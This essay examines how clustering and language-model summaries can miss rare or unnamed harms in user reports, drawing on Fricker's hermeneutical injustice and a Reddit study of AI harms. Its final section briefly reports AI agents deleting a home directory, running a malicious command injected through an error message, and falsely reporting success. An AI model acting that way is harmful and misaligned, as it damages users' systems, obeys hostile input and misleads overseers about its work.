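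Diaz-Rodriguez suggests two partial remedies, which are to let the summary list several subjects and to choose a more varied sample. One way to vary the sample is k-means++ sampling, which picks each new report with a probability proportional to the square of its distance from the nearest report already chosen. Suppose 5% of the reports in a cluster describe a different harm, and these are always twice as far from the chosen reports as the others are. Each would then be four times as likely as any other report to be picked next, and the chance that a sample of 10 misses them all would fall from 60% with uniform random sampling to about 17%. Because the method measures distance between embeddings, it cannot favour an unusual report whose embedding is close to those of ordinary ones.

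### Minority opinions in summaries of public debate

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well language models represent minority opinions when they are given all the texts. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions about topics such as tipping and tariffs. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a model's summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

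For two of the questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and looked at two kinds of minority. The first was people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second was semantic outliers, meaning opinions with unusual content. To find these outliers, the researchers compared how densely other opinions surrounded each embedding with the density around its neighbours, and took the most isolated tenth. They did this separately within each position on tariffs and within each of eight topics for the AI question.

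The table shows how much lower the summaries scored for representing each minority than for representing everyone else. The last column converts these gaps to points on the original five-point rating scale. One rating point equals 0.125 because the researchers fitted the ratings into the middle of the score scale.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Gap on the 0–1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
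| Self-identified minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| Self-identified minority, AI | about 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Semantic outliers, tariffs | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Semantic outliers, AI | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Random selection | 0.001–0.002 | about 0.01 |

These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but those for minorities are at least ten times as large as those for random selections of opinions. They are also substantial compared with the differences between models. The best of the 18 models averaged 0.622 across four qualities, including neutrality and informativeness, and the worst averaged 0.550. The largest gap for self-identified minorities on tariffs was slightly more than the difference between these two scores.

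An average can hide complete omissions. Suppose a summary represented nine out of ten outliers as well as it represented everyone else, with a score of 0.6, but left out the tenth, which scored 0.25, the equivalent of the lowest rating. The average gap would be 0.035, about what the researchers found. A loss of 0.035 for every outlier would give the same average, so the published gaps can't distinguish between the two cases. The difference is crucial for someone looking for a new harm, because they may still notice one that is described slightly less accurately, but not one that is left out.

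The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Of the opinions in at least one of them, only 9.0% were in both for tariffs and 9.6% for AI. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. People with unusual opinions often didn't realise they were unusual, including someone who argued that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. If the same is true of user reports, asking "Is your complaint unusual?" on a form would miss most of the unusual ones.

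The measured gaps depend on a judge whose scores correlate only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model used as a judge. The judge might give low scores to vague or oddly worded opinions even when the summary represents them, which would exaggerate the gaps. The analysis of minorities in these larger collections also covers only two questions.

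DeliberationBank also differs from a pool of uncategorized reports because it contains opinions rather than reports of harm. Everyone in it answered one of ten set questions, while uncategorized reports can contain complaints about almost anything. Its outliers were defined as about a tenth of the opinions, but the chatbot reports are only 0.14% of their pool. A summary of a public debate should probably give most of its space to common opinions, whereas an analyst looking for new harms needs a summary that gives most of its space to rare complaints, because the common ones are already in the harm taxonomy.

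### Comments that models write themselves

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can generate the comments that people send to US agencies about proposed regulations, not how well they summarize them. For each of 558 sets of documents about proposed regulations, the researchers had models read the proposal and suggest changes, then compared the suggestions with what people had written.

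Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a real commenter's claim. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims. Arguments from personal experience made up 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's claims and 5.8% of people's. Telling a model to write as a labour union or another interested group changed the share of matching claims by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Spangher and colleagues argue that the result extends to summaries. They write that if a tool reads 100,000 comments and always produces the procedural interpretation, the agency learns only what a typical lawyer would have said. This is plausible, but a model that summarizes comments is given the text, so it doesn't have to guess what people care about. Their results suggest that this difference matters. GPT-5's share of matching claims rose from 18.1% to 24.7% when the researchers gave it facts from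 comments on other proposals, a larger gain than any group role produced.

The study therefore shows what models tend to write when they have little information. The same tendency could affect how they rewrite reports. For example, a model might turn the woman's account of her chatbot double into a complaint about "missing consent procedures". Only a test with real reports could show how often this happens. Such a test would be useful because at least seven US federal agencies already report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

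To build the dataset, a language model condensed real comments by extracting 13.6 million claims from them. People checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the process and found 95% of them correct. This check is useful for finding common errors, but it provides little evidence about how well the model handles rare claims. If a kind of claim makes up 0.14% of the total, a random sample of 50 has only about a 7% chance of including an example.

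### What language models can do that clustering cannot

Despite these failures, language models may be more likely than older methods to find a small group of reports, partly because they can recognise the same complaint in different words. "He made a bot out of me" and "my ex talks to a program that answers like I would" share almost no vocabulary, and their embeddings may not be especially close. A model that describes both accurately will use similar words for each, which makes them easier to group.

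Some evidence supports this advantage. Lam and colleagues compared how many known topics different methods recovered from 213 summaries of bills in the US Congress. LLooM recovered 74% of them, GPT-4 Turbo 56% and BERTopic 29%. The comparison put BERTopic at a disadvantage, because its minimum cluster size was 2–3% of the texts (about four to six bills) and the 28 topics averaged fewer than eight bills each. LLooM missed about a quarter of the topics, even though the sample was drawn with those topics in mind. LLooM did no better than GPT-4 alone on Wikipedia articles.

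LLooM can also look for subgroups within a cluster. It prompts the model for patterns that connect some of the examples, and for the one or two examples that fit each pattern best, so the model doesn't have to find a description that fits everything. For the quarrels between former partners, it could return both "arguments after a break-up" and "chatbots made from old messages" if the input included enough of the chatbot reports and the analyst had requested more than one pattern.

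Once someone has noticed a new complaint, a language model can search for more examples. LLooM turns each concept into a yes-or-no question and applies it to every text. An analyst could use it to ask whether each of the 10,000 reports in the pool describes a chatbot made from the person's own messages. She could also ask this about the reports under "impersonation", which might recover the six that never entered the pool. If the model wrongly answered yes for 1% of the other reports in the pool, she would get about 100 false matches along with the fourteen real ones. She could read them all in an afternoon and discard the false matches.

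The method can also reveal concepts that experts have missed. Researchers who used LLooM to re-examine their own collection of political posts found one such concept, attacks on the other party's positions. The analysts in these case studies could edit the concepts and add their own, so the results reflect their expertise as well as the model's output.

An analyst can also ask a model to list exceptions, such as up to three complaints in each group that the summary doesn't fit. This should work better than the group roles in *DOCKET* did, because the necessary information is already in the reports. Diaz-Rodriguez tested k-LLMmeans with six different instructions on banking questions, and accuracy stayed between 66.3% and 67.5%, but all six asked for an ordinary summary, so the tests provide little evidence about asking for exceptions.

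Exceptions also take time to read. If each of 500 groups had three exceptions, an analyst would have 1,500 to read, which would take more than six hours at fifteen seconds each. Many would be ordinary complaints that the software had put in the wrong group. If the chatbot reports were scattered among several groups, they might appear as four or five exceptions, all worded differently, and the analyst would still have to notice that they describe the same kind of harm.

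## Whether reports of an unnamed wrong resemble one another

Most of the fourteen invented chatbot reports are easy to connect because the writers say that a former partner turned their old messages into a chatbot. People who suffer an unnamed wrong, one for which they have no shared word or concept, may instead write about their health, a quarrel or a decision to leave. Their reports could then have too little in common for software to group them. The best-known example in philosophers' work on such gaps is a woman who could not explain to an official why she had left her job.

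### Carmita Wood and hermeneutical injustice

Carmita Wood, a Black single mother of two, began working in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) recounts how the professor brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and stood in her line of sight and moved his hand suggestively in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm, which several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer to another department, did not get one, and quit.

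Wood then applied for unemployment benefits. When an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were "personal". The department denied her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a feminist group whose members discussed their experiences. Wood told the group what the professor had done, and every woman there had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it. To advertise the meeting they needed a name for its subject, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

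The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that Wood suffered two injustices. The professor harassed her, and she then could not make this understood because there was no concept for what he had done. Fricker calls the second hermeneutical injustice, after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. She described it in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) and made Wood a central case in chapter 7 of *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). According to her later definition, which Clanchy adopts, a person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she tries to understand an important social experience, or to make others understand it, and fails largely because of hermeneutical marginalization. A group is hermeneutically marginalized when its members have little or no part in producing the interpretations that a society shares.

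Marginalization makes the failure unjust rather than unlucky, so an unnamed wrong need not involve hermeneutical injustice. People may have no word for a chatbot made from their messages because such chatbots are new. The writers lack a common term whether the cause is marginalization or novelty, but the cause may affect how long this lasts. A word for a new gadget can spread within months, but a wrong can go unnamed for generations because nobody listens to the people affected.

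Fricker also claims that Wood could not properly understand the experience herself. Clanchy notes that several critics find this hard to reconcile with her decision to seek help from a feminist group in particular. The claim that she could not make the official understand is less controversial. The difference matters for user reports because a woman who understands what happened to her but expects a stranger not to understand may write a very different report from a woman who is still puzzled by it.

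### From a missing concept to scattered reports

Fricker was not writing about software, but her account suggests an argument against relying on it:

1. Clustering groups reports that are similar in their wording or in a model's representation of them.
2. People who share no concept for a wrong describe it in different terms, such as an illness, a quarrel or a reason for quitting.
3. Reports of an unnamed wrong may therefore not form a group, however many there are.

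Wood's own case fits the argument. She told her doctors about a painful arm, asked Cornell for a transfer, and gave the Department of Labor "personal" reasons for resigning. If someone had pooled these three records with thousands of others, software would probably have grouped the first with reports of painful arms, the second with transfer requests, and the third with resignations. All three resulted from the same professor's conduct, but nothing in Clanchy's account suggests that any of them mentioned it.

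A person without the right concept may also use one that fits badly. In Clanchy's example, Wood could have said the professor made her feel uncomfortable. This would have been true, but clustering could easily group a complaint about discomfort at work with complaints about rude colleagues.

Having more reports of an unnamed wrong helps only modestly if the software clusters reports by subject. Suppose 300 people report the same wrong. A third of them write about their health, a third about a quarrel and a third about closing an account, and 900 other people send ordinary complaints about each subject. Each of the three clusters then has 1,000 reports, and 10% of them are about the wrong. If twice as many people reported the wrong, the share would rise only to 18%. The 300 reports would easily pass a minimum group size of 50 if they were together, but they are split among the three clusters.

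An analyst might still discover an unnamed wrong whose reports are scattered among clusters of ordinary complaints, if there are enough of them. With 200 such reports in each cluster, finer clustering might separate them out, and the analyst might then notice the same odd detail in three separate groups. But this requires the writers to mention the detail.

### Three complaints about one wrong

The following invented complaints come from three women whose former partners have each made a chatbot from their messages.

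- **Complaint A:** "I haven't slept properly for weeks and I get chest pains. My ex fed our old messages into a program that talks like me. My doctor calls it anxiety."
- **Complaint B:** "My ex and I can't stop fighting about the break-up. He says he doesn't need me to reply any more because his app does it for me, in my own words."
- **Complaint C:** "Please close my account and delete everything I ever sent to anyone. My reasons are personal."

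| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that imitates the writer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Messages she sent in the past | Yes | Only implied | Yes |
| What she presents as the problem | Poor health | A quarrel | An account she wants closed |
| Cluster it would probably join | Anxiety and sleep | Break-ups | Account deletion |

A method that counts words would find little similarity among A, B and C. Apart from very common words such as "my", A and B share only "ex", and C shares nothing with either. An embedding could do better, because a model may treat "a program that talks like me" and "his app does it for me, in my own words" as similar. But two of the three sentences in A are about the writer's health, and those sentences also affect A's embedding.

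A simplified formula shows what has to happen for A and B to end up together. Suppose the squared distance between two reports depends only on whether they describe different events and whether they present different problems:

$$d^2 = a\,u + b\,v$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the events differ and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is 1 if the problems differ and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$ and $b$ depend on the model's training. Complaints A and B describe the same kind of event but present it as different problems, so their squared distance is $b$. Complaint A and an ordinary complaint about anxiety describe different events but present them as the same problem, so their squared distance is $a$. Complaint A is therefore closer to B than to the ordinary complaint only if $a$ is larger than $b$.

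An analyst can change this balance by having a language model first answer a narrow question about each report, such as "What did someone do to the writer?" The analyst can ask this without knowing what the wrong is. For A and B, the answers would probably both mention a former partner and a program that imitates her. They would leave out the chest pains and the fighting, which lowers $b$. For C, the correct answer is "not stated". No algorithm can recover an event that the writer left out, and a model that guessed would be as likely to guess wrongly about hundreds of ordinary requests to close an account.

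Premise 2 therefore combines two problems. Writers may describe the same event in different words, or they may leave the event out. Better software can partly correct the first problem but not the second.

### Words that people have before institutions do

Wood's story also contains an objection to premise 2. Shared circumstances were enough for the women in Farley's group to recognise what Wood described before anyone had named it. They looked for a name only because they had a meeting to advertise.

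Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, generalises this objection. He warns against tying people's ability to make sense of their lives too closely to the terms available to them. In his view, labels come late in a long struggle to communicate. Women whose partners abused them tried to express it long before anyone spoke of "domestic violence" or "marital rape", and gay people could signal to one another that others were oppressing them before the word "homophobia" was in use.

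This is convincing as history, but it weakens premise 2 less than it first appears to. The premise requires only that people who lack a concept express themselves differently from one another, not that they stay silent. Medina describes abused women's early attempts to express themselves as fragmentary and precarious, and such attempts probably do differ. According to Medina, people arrive at common ways of speaking by repeatedly trying to talk to themselves, to those around them and eventually to other groups. Wood's listeners could ask her in person what she meant. Fourteen people who fill in a form separately have had no such conversation, so their descriptions have had less chance to converge.

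The argument is therefore strongest for people who are isolated from one another. Once they find each other, in a support group or an online forum, their reports should become more alike and easier to cluster. By then, however, an analyst could also have learned about the wrong by reading the forum.

Other critics ask whose concepts are missing. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, sets out their dispute with Fricker using diagrams of overlapping sets. Let $R_i$ be the set of concepts that members of group $i$ can use. Fricker wrote of a gap in "the collective hermeneutical resource", the concepts a society shares. Medina took this to mean every concept that any group has:

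$$R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

Rebecca Mason, in a paper from 2011, and Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, took Fricker to assume a single stock of concepts on which everyone depends. On either reading, a gap means that nobody has the concept, and the account overlooks groups that have made their own. Fricker replied in 2016 that she had meant only the concepts that nearly everyone has and can expect others to understand:

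$$R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

A concept can be missing from this intersection even if one community uses it every day. Goetze calls producing such concepts hermeneutical dissent, and gives the example of "agender", a word for people without a gender. Members of LGBTQ+ communities may understand the word well, while many outsiders do not. Wood's case is extreme because, according to Fricker, no group had the concept of sexual harassment at the time.

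If a community has its own word for a wrong and its members use it in their reports, clustering should work unusually well. In the studies of topic models, rare words repeated by several people helped small subjects form topics. But someone who doubts that a moderator will know her community's word has good reason to replace it with "harassment" or "bullying". A language model that rewrites reports in standard terms could make the same replacement. Several communities may also have different words for the same wrong, and each word could then produce its own small cluster.

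Goetze's other main example is Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after the birth of her son. She and her husband blamed her for it until a friend took her to a feminist meeting, where she learned that postpartum depression is a medical condition. Nobody had wronged her by causing the depression, but the case shows another way reports go missing, because Sanford had no reason to complain to anyone while she thought the fault was hers.

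People also keep quiet about things they understand. Medina draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who studied why Black women in the United States had long said little in public about sexuality and sexual violence. Collins found that powerful institutions suppressed their voices, but that the women also had reasons to choose silence. Speaking out could expose Black men to further stigma, and women who already faced degrading stereotypes protected themselves by discussing such matters only in private. Similarly, the woman who wrote complaint C may know exactly what her former partner did and have decided not to tell the platform's staff.

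Goetze argues that hermeneutical injustice occurs when an experience is unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person who has it or to someone she is trying to tell. If she cannot make sense of it, her report is likely to be vague or missing, and the grouping stage may fail. If she understands it but her listener does not, many people may send clear, similar reports that form a perfect cluster, and the analyst who reads it may still not understand the complaint. This could happen when agender people write to a platform whose staff know of only two genders. The argument from dissimilar reports applies only when people cannot make sense of their own experience.

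*Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012) uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases in which people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that others have developed from their own experience. An analyst may be doing this when they file a cluster built around an unfamiliar word under "harassment" because the taxonomy lacks that word. Dotson warns that people who set out to identify exclusions from shared knowledge can reproduce them. For example, a company that announces it has discovered an "unnamed" wrong may be overlooking a community that named it years ago.

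### Whether a language model needs the concept

Premise 1 is true of clustering software, but which reports count as similar depends on how the software represents them. If the women in Farley's group could recognise a pattern that had no name, perhaps a language model can too.

A model trained only on text written before 1975 would have no term for sexual harassment, but its training data would have included professors, assistants, unwanted touching and people who quit their jobs. Given a full account from Wood, it could presumably write that a senior man repeatedly touched a woman who could not avoid him without losing her income. It might write nearly the same sentence about a waitress's account of her manager. The two summaries would have similar embeddings, although neither contained the concept of sexual harassment. Grouping needs only the elements from which people later built the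 concept, and most new wrongs probably combine familiar elements in a new way.

The model may select the wrong parts of a report. Medina distinguishes between listeners who cannot tell what a speaker is talking about and listeners who have a ready interpretation that distorts it, such as hearing an account of harassment as an overreaction to "harmless flirting". A model trained on text from a period when this interpretation was common might summarize Wood's account as "employee dislikes a colleague's attentions". This summary would leave out the difference in power, and her report would be grouped with complaints about awkward office romances. A model with no suitable concept might instead copy out the details, so a distorting concept could do more damage than a missing one.

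Marginalization makes this more likely. If men write most of the text about working life, a model learns mainly how men describe it. The women in Farley's group could also use their own memories to fill in what Wood left out of her story, whereas a model can draw only on what somebody wrote down.

Existing tests of language models don't settle whether reports of an unnamed wrong resemble one another. Lam and colleagues showed that such models recover more topics than older methods from a collection of bills, but those topics presumably appeared in the models' training text under their usual names. Researchers can't test today's models on Wood's case either, because the training text is full of discussions of sexual harassment. A fair test would require a model trained only on text from before a particular wrong had a name, and complaints that victims wrote before they had that name.

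The chatbot reports are probably among the easier cases, since the chatbot and the messages are concrete details that most people describing the event would mention. Wrongs made up of many small acts are likely to be harder. One of Fricker's examples, which Goetze also discusses, is Joe Rose in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A religious zealot stalks and harasses Joe under the delusion that Joe loves him. Joe knows that something is badly wrong but cannot convince his partner or the police. If one report described a man waiting outside a house and another described an unwanted letter, they might look like two minor nuisances. The wrong lies in the connection between them, so a model that summarized each report separately would miss it.

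### A cluster is not a wrong

Even if reports of an unnamed wrong form a cluster, the cluster is distinct from the wrong. A cluster is a statistical grouping that depends on the other reports in the pool and on the analyst's settings. If the analyst raises the minimum cluster size from 10 to 15, a cluster of eleven reports disappears, but the harm to the eleven writers is unchanged. A single report can describe a wrong but can't show that a cluster exists.

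One cluster can contain several wrongs. Suppose the software groups together reports about chatbots that imitate real people. Some come from women whose former partners used private messages to build them, and who might object to a betrayal of intimacy. Others come from employees whose company trained a chatbot on their emails to replace them, and who might object to losing their livelihoods. A few come from politicians who object to a parody and may have no valid complaint. The texts are similar because they all mention imitation by a chatbot, but a rule that treated them alike would be wrong for at least one group.

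One wrong can also be spread across many clusters, as Wood's three records would have been. Absorption and fragmentation count as technical faults only if someone has already decided which reports belong together, since any two reports are alike in some ways and different in others. To treat a professor's hand in his pocket and a manager's remarks as the same wrong, a person must judge that both are unwelcome sexual conduct by someone with power over the victim, and that the physical differences matter less. An embedding model measures similarity in a way it learned for other purposes, which may not give weight to the features that make an act wrong.

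In *Oppression and Incredulity*, Mason gives another reason to separate what people describe from how they describe it. Philosophers have argued that the descriptions speakers associate with "water" do not determine what the word refers to. People talked about the same substance long before they knew its chemistry, even when their beliefs about it were false. Mason argues that the same is true of words for social kinds, such as "woman". Extending this to kinds of wrong is a further step, but a natural one. If the extension is right, two people can report the same wrong while describing it differently, or even mistakenly, and we cannot determine from embeddings of their descriptions alone whether the wrong is the same.

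Naming a cluster after its most typical members instead of its cause can exclude other cases, as happened in the early history of AIDS. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, recalls that Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer previously found mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in younger and otherwise healthy men in San Francisco in the late 1970s. Because the disease seemed to be associated with gay men, one of its early names was "gay-related immune deficiency". Transfusion recipients and health workers with the same disease did not fit this name, and their cases remained uncategorized for several years. An analyst of user reports can make the same mistake. If she called the new category "chatbots made by former partners", a report about a chatbot made by the writer's mother would go back under "other".

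### What "other" does to the people in it

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They regard this as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice, since classifications bring advantages to some people and suffering to others. Designers who give a form a box for "spam" and none for Wood's experience make such a choice, whether or not they notice.

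"Other" hides the differences between the people who choose it. In her later essay, Star lists what "none of the above" can contain, including things that are undiscovered, unspeakable, shameful or stigmatized. "Incoherent" can cover a person with Alzheimer's disease, someone writing in a second language and someone who is tired of surveys. She argues that nobody can tell such cases apart without looking into the experiences behind them. Clustering groups reports by similarities in their text, which may be weak evidence of why each writer found no category. A platform that deletes incoherent reports before clustering would lose some of the first attempts to describe something new. Medina adds that people who struggle to express an unfamiliar experience tend to lose credibility, and that listeners who doubt them understand them even less.

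Some systems put cases in the residual category because they are rare. Star quotes the rules of the Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations, which put an occupation under "not elsewhere classified" if it lacks "numerical significance". She points out that this rule would put the prime minister in the residual category, and that a similar rule for diseases would put rare cases of bubonic plague there. The same reasoning would leave the chatbot reports in "other" even after an analyst had recognised them.

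How much the lack of a category harms a person depends on what they need the category for. Wood needed the official to understand her because her benefits depended on having a reason that the department recognised. Clanchy observes that a generous, unconditional basic income would have removed this need. Similarly, a woman who can have her messages deleted without giving a reason is harmed less by the lack of a category than one who must first prove a violation. But she may also want the platform to acknowledge what happened, which deletion alone would not do.

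Star also distinguishes between being the only "other" and being one of many. She imagines an isolated teenager with Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979 who knows of no one else with the disease. People who share a condition with millions of others also suffer, but together they can start a social movement. People are often wrong about which position they are in. In DeliberationBank, for example, most of the people who felt they were in a minority did not have unusual opinions. Wood learned that she was one of many by talking to other women. Someone who selects "other" on a form learns nothing about the people who did the same, even if an analyst at the platform later sees their reports side by side.

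Fricker uses the term "epistemic objectification" for treating someone only as a source of information, like a footprint or a thermometer, and not as an informant, a person who tells you something. She thinks this can be acceptable if one treats the same people as informants at other times. Medina argues that people should also be able to ask questions and interpret what happened to them, because an informant only answers someone else's questions. Software that clusters reports uses the people who wrote them as sources, which is hardly objectionable in a first search through 10,000 texts. But if the platform never contacts them, an analyst who may never have experienced anything similar has to decide alone what their reports have in common and what to call it.

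## What counts as finding a new harm, and what has been found

An analyst who finds an unfamiliar harm in a cluster of reports may call it new. She could mean that nobody suffered it before, that it has become more common, that her taxonomy has no category for it, or that nobody who could have stopped it knew about it. Each claim needs different evidence, and studies of reports and similar texts have mostly supported the weaker ones. For example, a team at Google found harms on Reddit that were missing from an expert taxonomy, but people had already noticed the most striking of them.

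### Four kinds of novelty

| Claim | What the analyst has to show | What can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| New in the world | Nobody suffered the harm before a certain date | Older cases may exist under other names |
| Newly frequent | The harm happens more often than it did | People may only be reporting it more often |
| Missing from a taxonomy | No category in a particular list covers it | A more detailed list may include it |
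| Unknown to those who could act | Staff, regulators or makers did not know of it when she found it | They may have known and done nothing |

A harm can be new in only one of these ways. The official who handled Carmita Wood's claim had no category for what the professor did to her, but it was neither new in the world nor newly frequent, since every woman in Lin Farley's group had experienced something similar. The invented chatbots made from private messages are probably new in the world, because software that imitates a person well is recent.

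Report counts are especially easy to misread. Adding an option to a reporting form can make an old harm seem to have become more common, as Bluesky's option for unlabeled adult content may have done.

Finding a new case of harm is also different from finding a new kind of harm. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio uncovered networks of spam accounts, which is useful to the staff who can close them, but spam was already a known kind of harm.

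### From 5.7 million Reddit posts to 47 subcategories

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) built a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. These are public posts, not user reports, and many of the writers wanted advice or a debate rather than action from a company. But the posts are free text about things that went wrong, and the researchers gave the software no existing harm categories to start from.

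To decide which Reddit communities to include, they first picked 90 by hand, used posts from these to write instructions for a language model, and had the model check a sample of posts from all active communities in May and June 2026. They kept the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm. This favours communities where people talk about AI anyway. If the women with chatbot doubles had posted in a forum about break-ups, where few posts mention AI, the whole forum could have been excluded.

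The model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then read 5.7 million posts and kept the 575,000 it classified as being about AI harm. For each of these, it wrote a short summary and extracted a few concepts, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". The model merged the resulting 1.6 million concepts in batches of 200, removing duplicates and rewordings, until 43,000 remained. The researchers gave it the 20,000 concepts that occurred in the most posts in a single prompt, and it arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Finally, the model reread the full posts and assigned each one to every category that fitted.

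Two researchers checked samples from most of these steps:

| Step | Sample | Model's result | Agreement between the two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping posts about AI harm | 100 posts | 84% accuracy, 70% precision, 97% recall | 90% |
| Coding six features, such as who suffered the harm | 94 posts | 86% of codes correct | 82% |
| Summarizing posts | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% complete | 92% and 93% |
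| Assigning posts to categories | 129 labels on 60 posts | 89% of labels correct | 72% |

Precision is the share of the posts the model kept that were about AI harm. Recall is the share of all posts about AI harm that the model kept. The recall of 97% is less reassuring about rare complaints than it looks, because it comes from a sample of 50 posts the model had kept and 50 it had rejected. The published figures imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harm, and 35 out of 36 is 97%.

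In the full collection, the model rejected nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in fifty of the 5.18 million rejected posts was about AI harm, the model discarded about 104,000 relevant posts and kept about 402,000, so its recall was about 80%. But the one-in-fifty rate is based on a single post. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, which would put the recall between about 42% and 99%.

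The table has no row for merging the concepts or arranging them into a hierarchy, the steps where a small group can most easily disappear. Readers can work out some of this risk from the published numbers.

Rowe and colleagues cut the list from 43,000 concepts to 20,000 and did not test what difference this made. The cut probably did less damage than its size suggests. The model extracted an average of 4.89 concepts per post, or about 2.8 million mentions in all, which is slightly too few for 20,000 concepts to occur in 141 posts each. Any concept that occurred in more than 140 posts was therefore certain to make the list, unless the model had split it into several differently worded ones.

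The next step cut much more drastically, from 20,000 concepts to 47 subcategories, an average of about 425 concepts in each. The smallest subcategory, plagiarism, holds 1,324 posts. A harm as common as the fourteen chatbot reports, at 0.14%, would occur in about 800 of the 575,000 posts. It would easily make the cut to 20,000 concepts but would be smaller than every subcategory in the finished taxonomy. The researchers had also asked for two to eight subcategories under each heading, which left little room for small ones.

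Some posts fit none of the finished taxonomy's specific categories. The model put 21,629 posts under "Other", and it gave another 8,095 the general label for psychological distress because none of the four subcategories fitted. An analyst looking for harms that the taxonomy lacks could start with those 8,095 posts, because "Other" probably contains many posts that have nothing to do with AI harm. The filter had a precision of 70%, so it let through about 172,000 such irrelevant posts. That is far more than "Other" holds, so most of them must have received a harm label. Many may be under "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", which covers 45% of all the posts.

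### What the taxonomy missed and what it added

To see how complete their taxonomy was, the researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository's list of 24 kinds of risk, which experts compiled from existing literature. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8, and did not cover 3. For example, it only partly covered the MIT entry that combines cyberattacks and weapons development, because it included cyberattacks but not weapons development.

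The three missing risks are the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Rowe and colleagues searched their data for these and the partly covered themes, and found posts about them, but too few to form their own categories. This is direct evidence that this kind of pipeline can lose a small theme between the texts and the finished list. The researchers discovered the loss only because they could look for themes from the MIT taxonomy, so the same check can't be made for a harm that isn't on any list.

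Conversely, they say the MIT taxonomy lacks four harms: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of people's data for training without consent, the burden of adopting AI at work too early, and grief at the loss of AI companions. However, in their own comparison they match the first three, at least in part, with broader MIT entries. For instance, they list the gig-work subcategory under both unequal performance across groups and declining job quality. Much of the difference is therefore in the level of detail, and a list of 47 entries will usually make finer distinctions than a list of 24.

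Dividing a known harm into parts is a smaller achievement than finding one that nobody had listed, but it can still be useful. The Reddit taxonomy divides privacy into leaks of personal information, leaks of company secrets, training without consent, and surveillance, and each needs a different remedy. Someone afraid that a deleted therapy chat will leak needs a clear policy on deletion, which would not help an employee whose manager uses AI to monitor her calls.

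### Grief at the loss of AI companions

Grief over AI companions is the only one of the four that the researchers did not match with any MIT entry. It contains 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of the total, by people who had lost a chatbot they were attached to or whose chatbot's personality had changed. More than half of the posts come from three communities about ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters.

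The number of posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises followed changes at Character.AI, including age restrictions in October 2025. Some users wrote as if someone had died. Others denied wanting an AI friend and said they missed a model's tone and should have had a choice.

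There is good evidence that this harm was missing from a taxonomy. The posts also increased both in number and as a share of the collection, which supports the claim that the harm became more frequent, at least on Reddit.

The harm was already known, however. OpenAI briefly restored GPT-4o in 2025 after users protested, so the company knew about the problem at the time and could act on it. Rowe and colleagues also cite earlier work by De Freitas and Cohen warning that changes to companion apps can distress users. The Google team started with 90 communities, including several about companion apps such as Replika and Soulmate AI, so the researchers already had some idea of where to look.

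The team argues that the effect of the product changes was visible in its data within days. The dates on the posts support this, but the team ran its analysis with a version of Gemini from August 2026, a year after the first rise. Although someone who had run the software in August 2025 might have seen the rise quickly, the study doesn't show that the software would have created a category for grief from the posts available then.

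### Harms whose numbers are growing

The Google team found another steep rise, in early 2026, in posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's computer or accounts. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another described a coding agent that tried to fix an error by running a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer.

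The subcategories for these posts have familiar names, such as "Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking Exploits", but Rowe and colleagues consider the complaint in them more novel: users often could not tell what an agent had done, and some agents reported success when they had failed. The researchers counted posts to see which subcategories were growing, but they learned what was new about the complaints by reading examples. From the model's labels alone, they would have learned only that more people were writing about known security problems.

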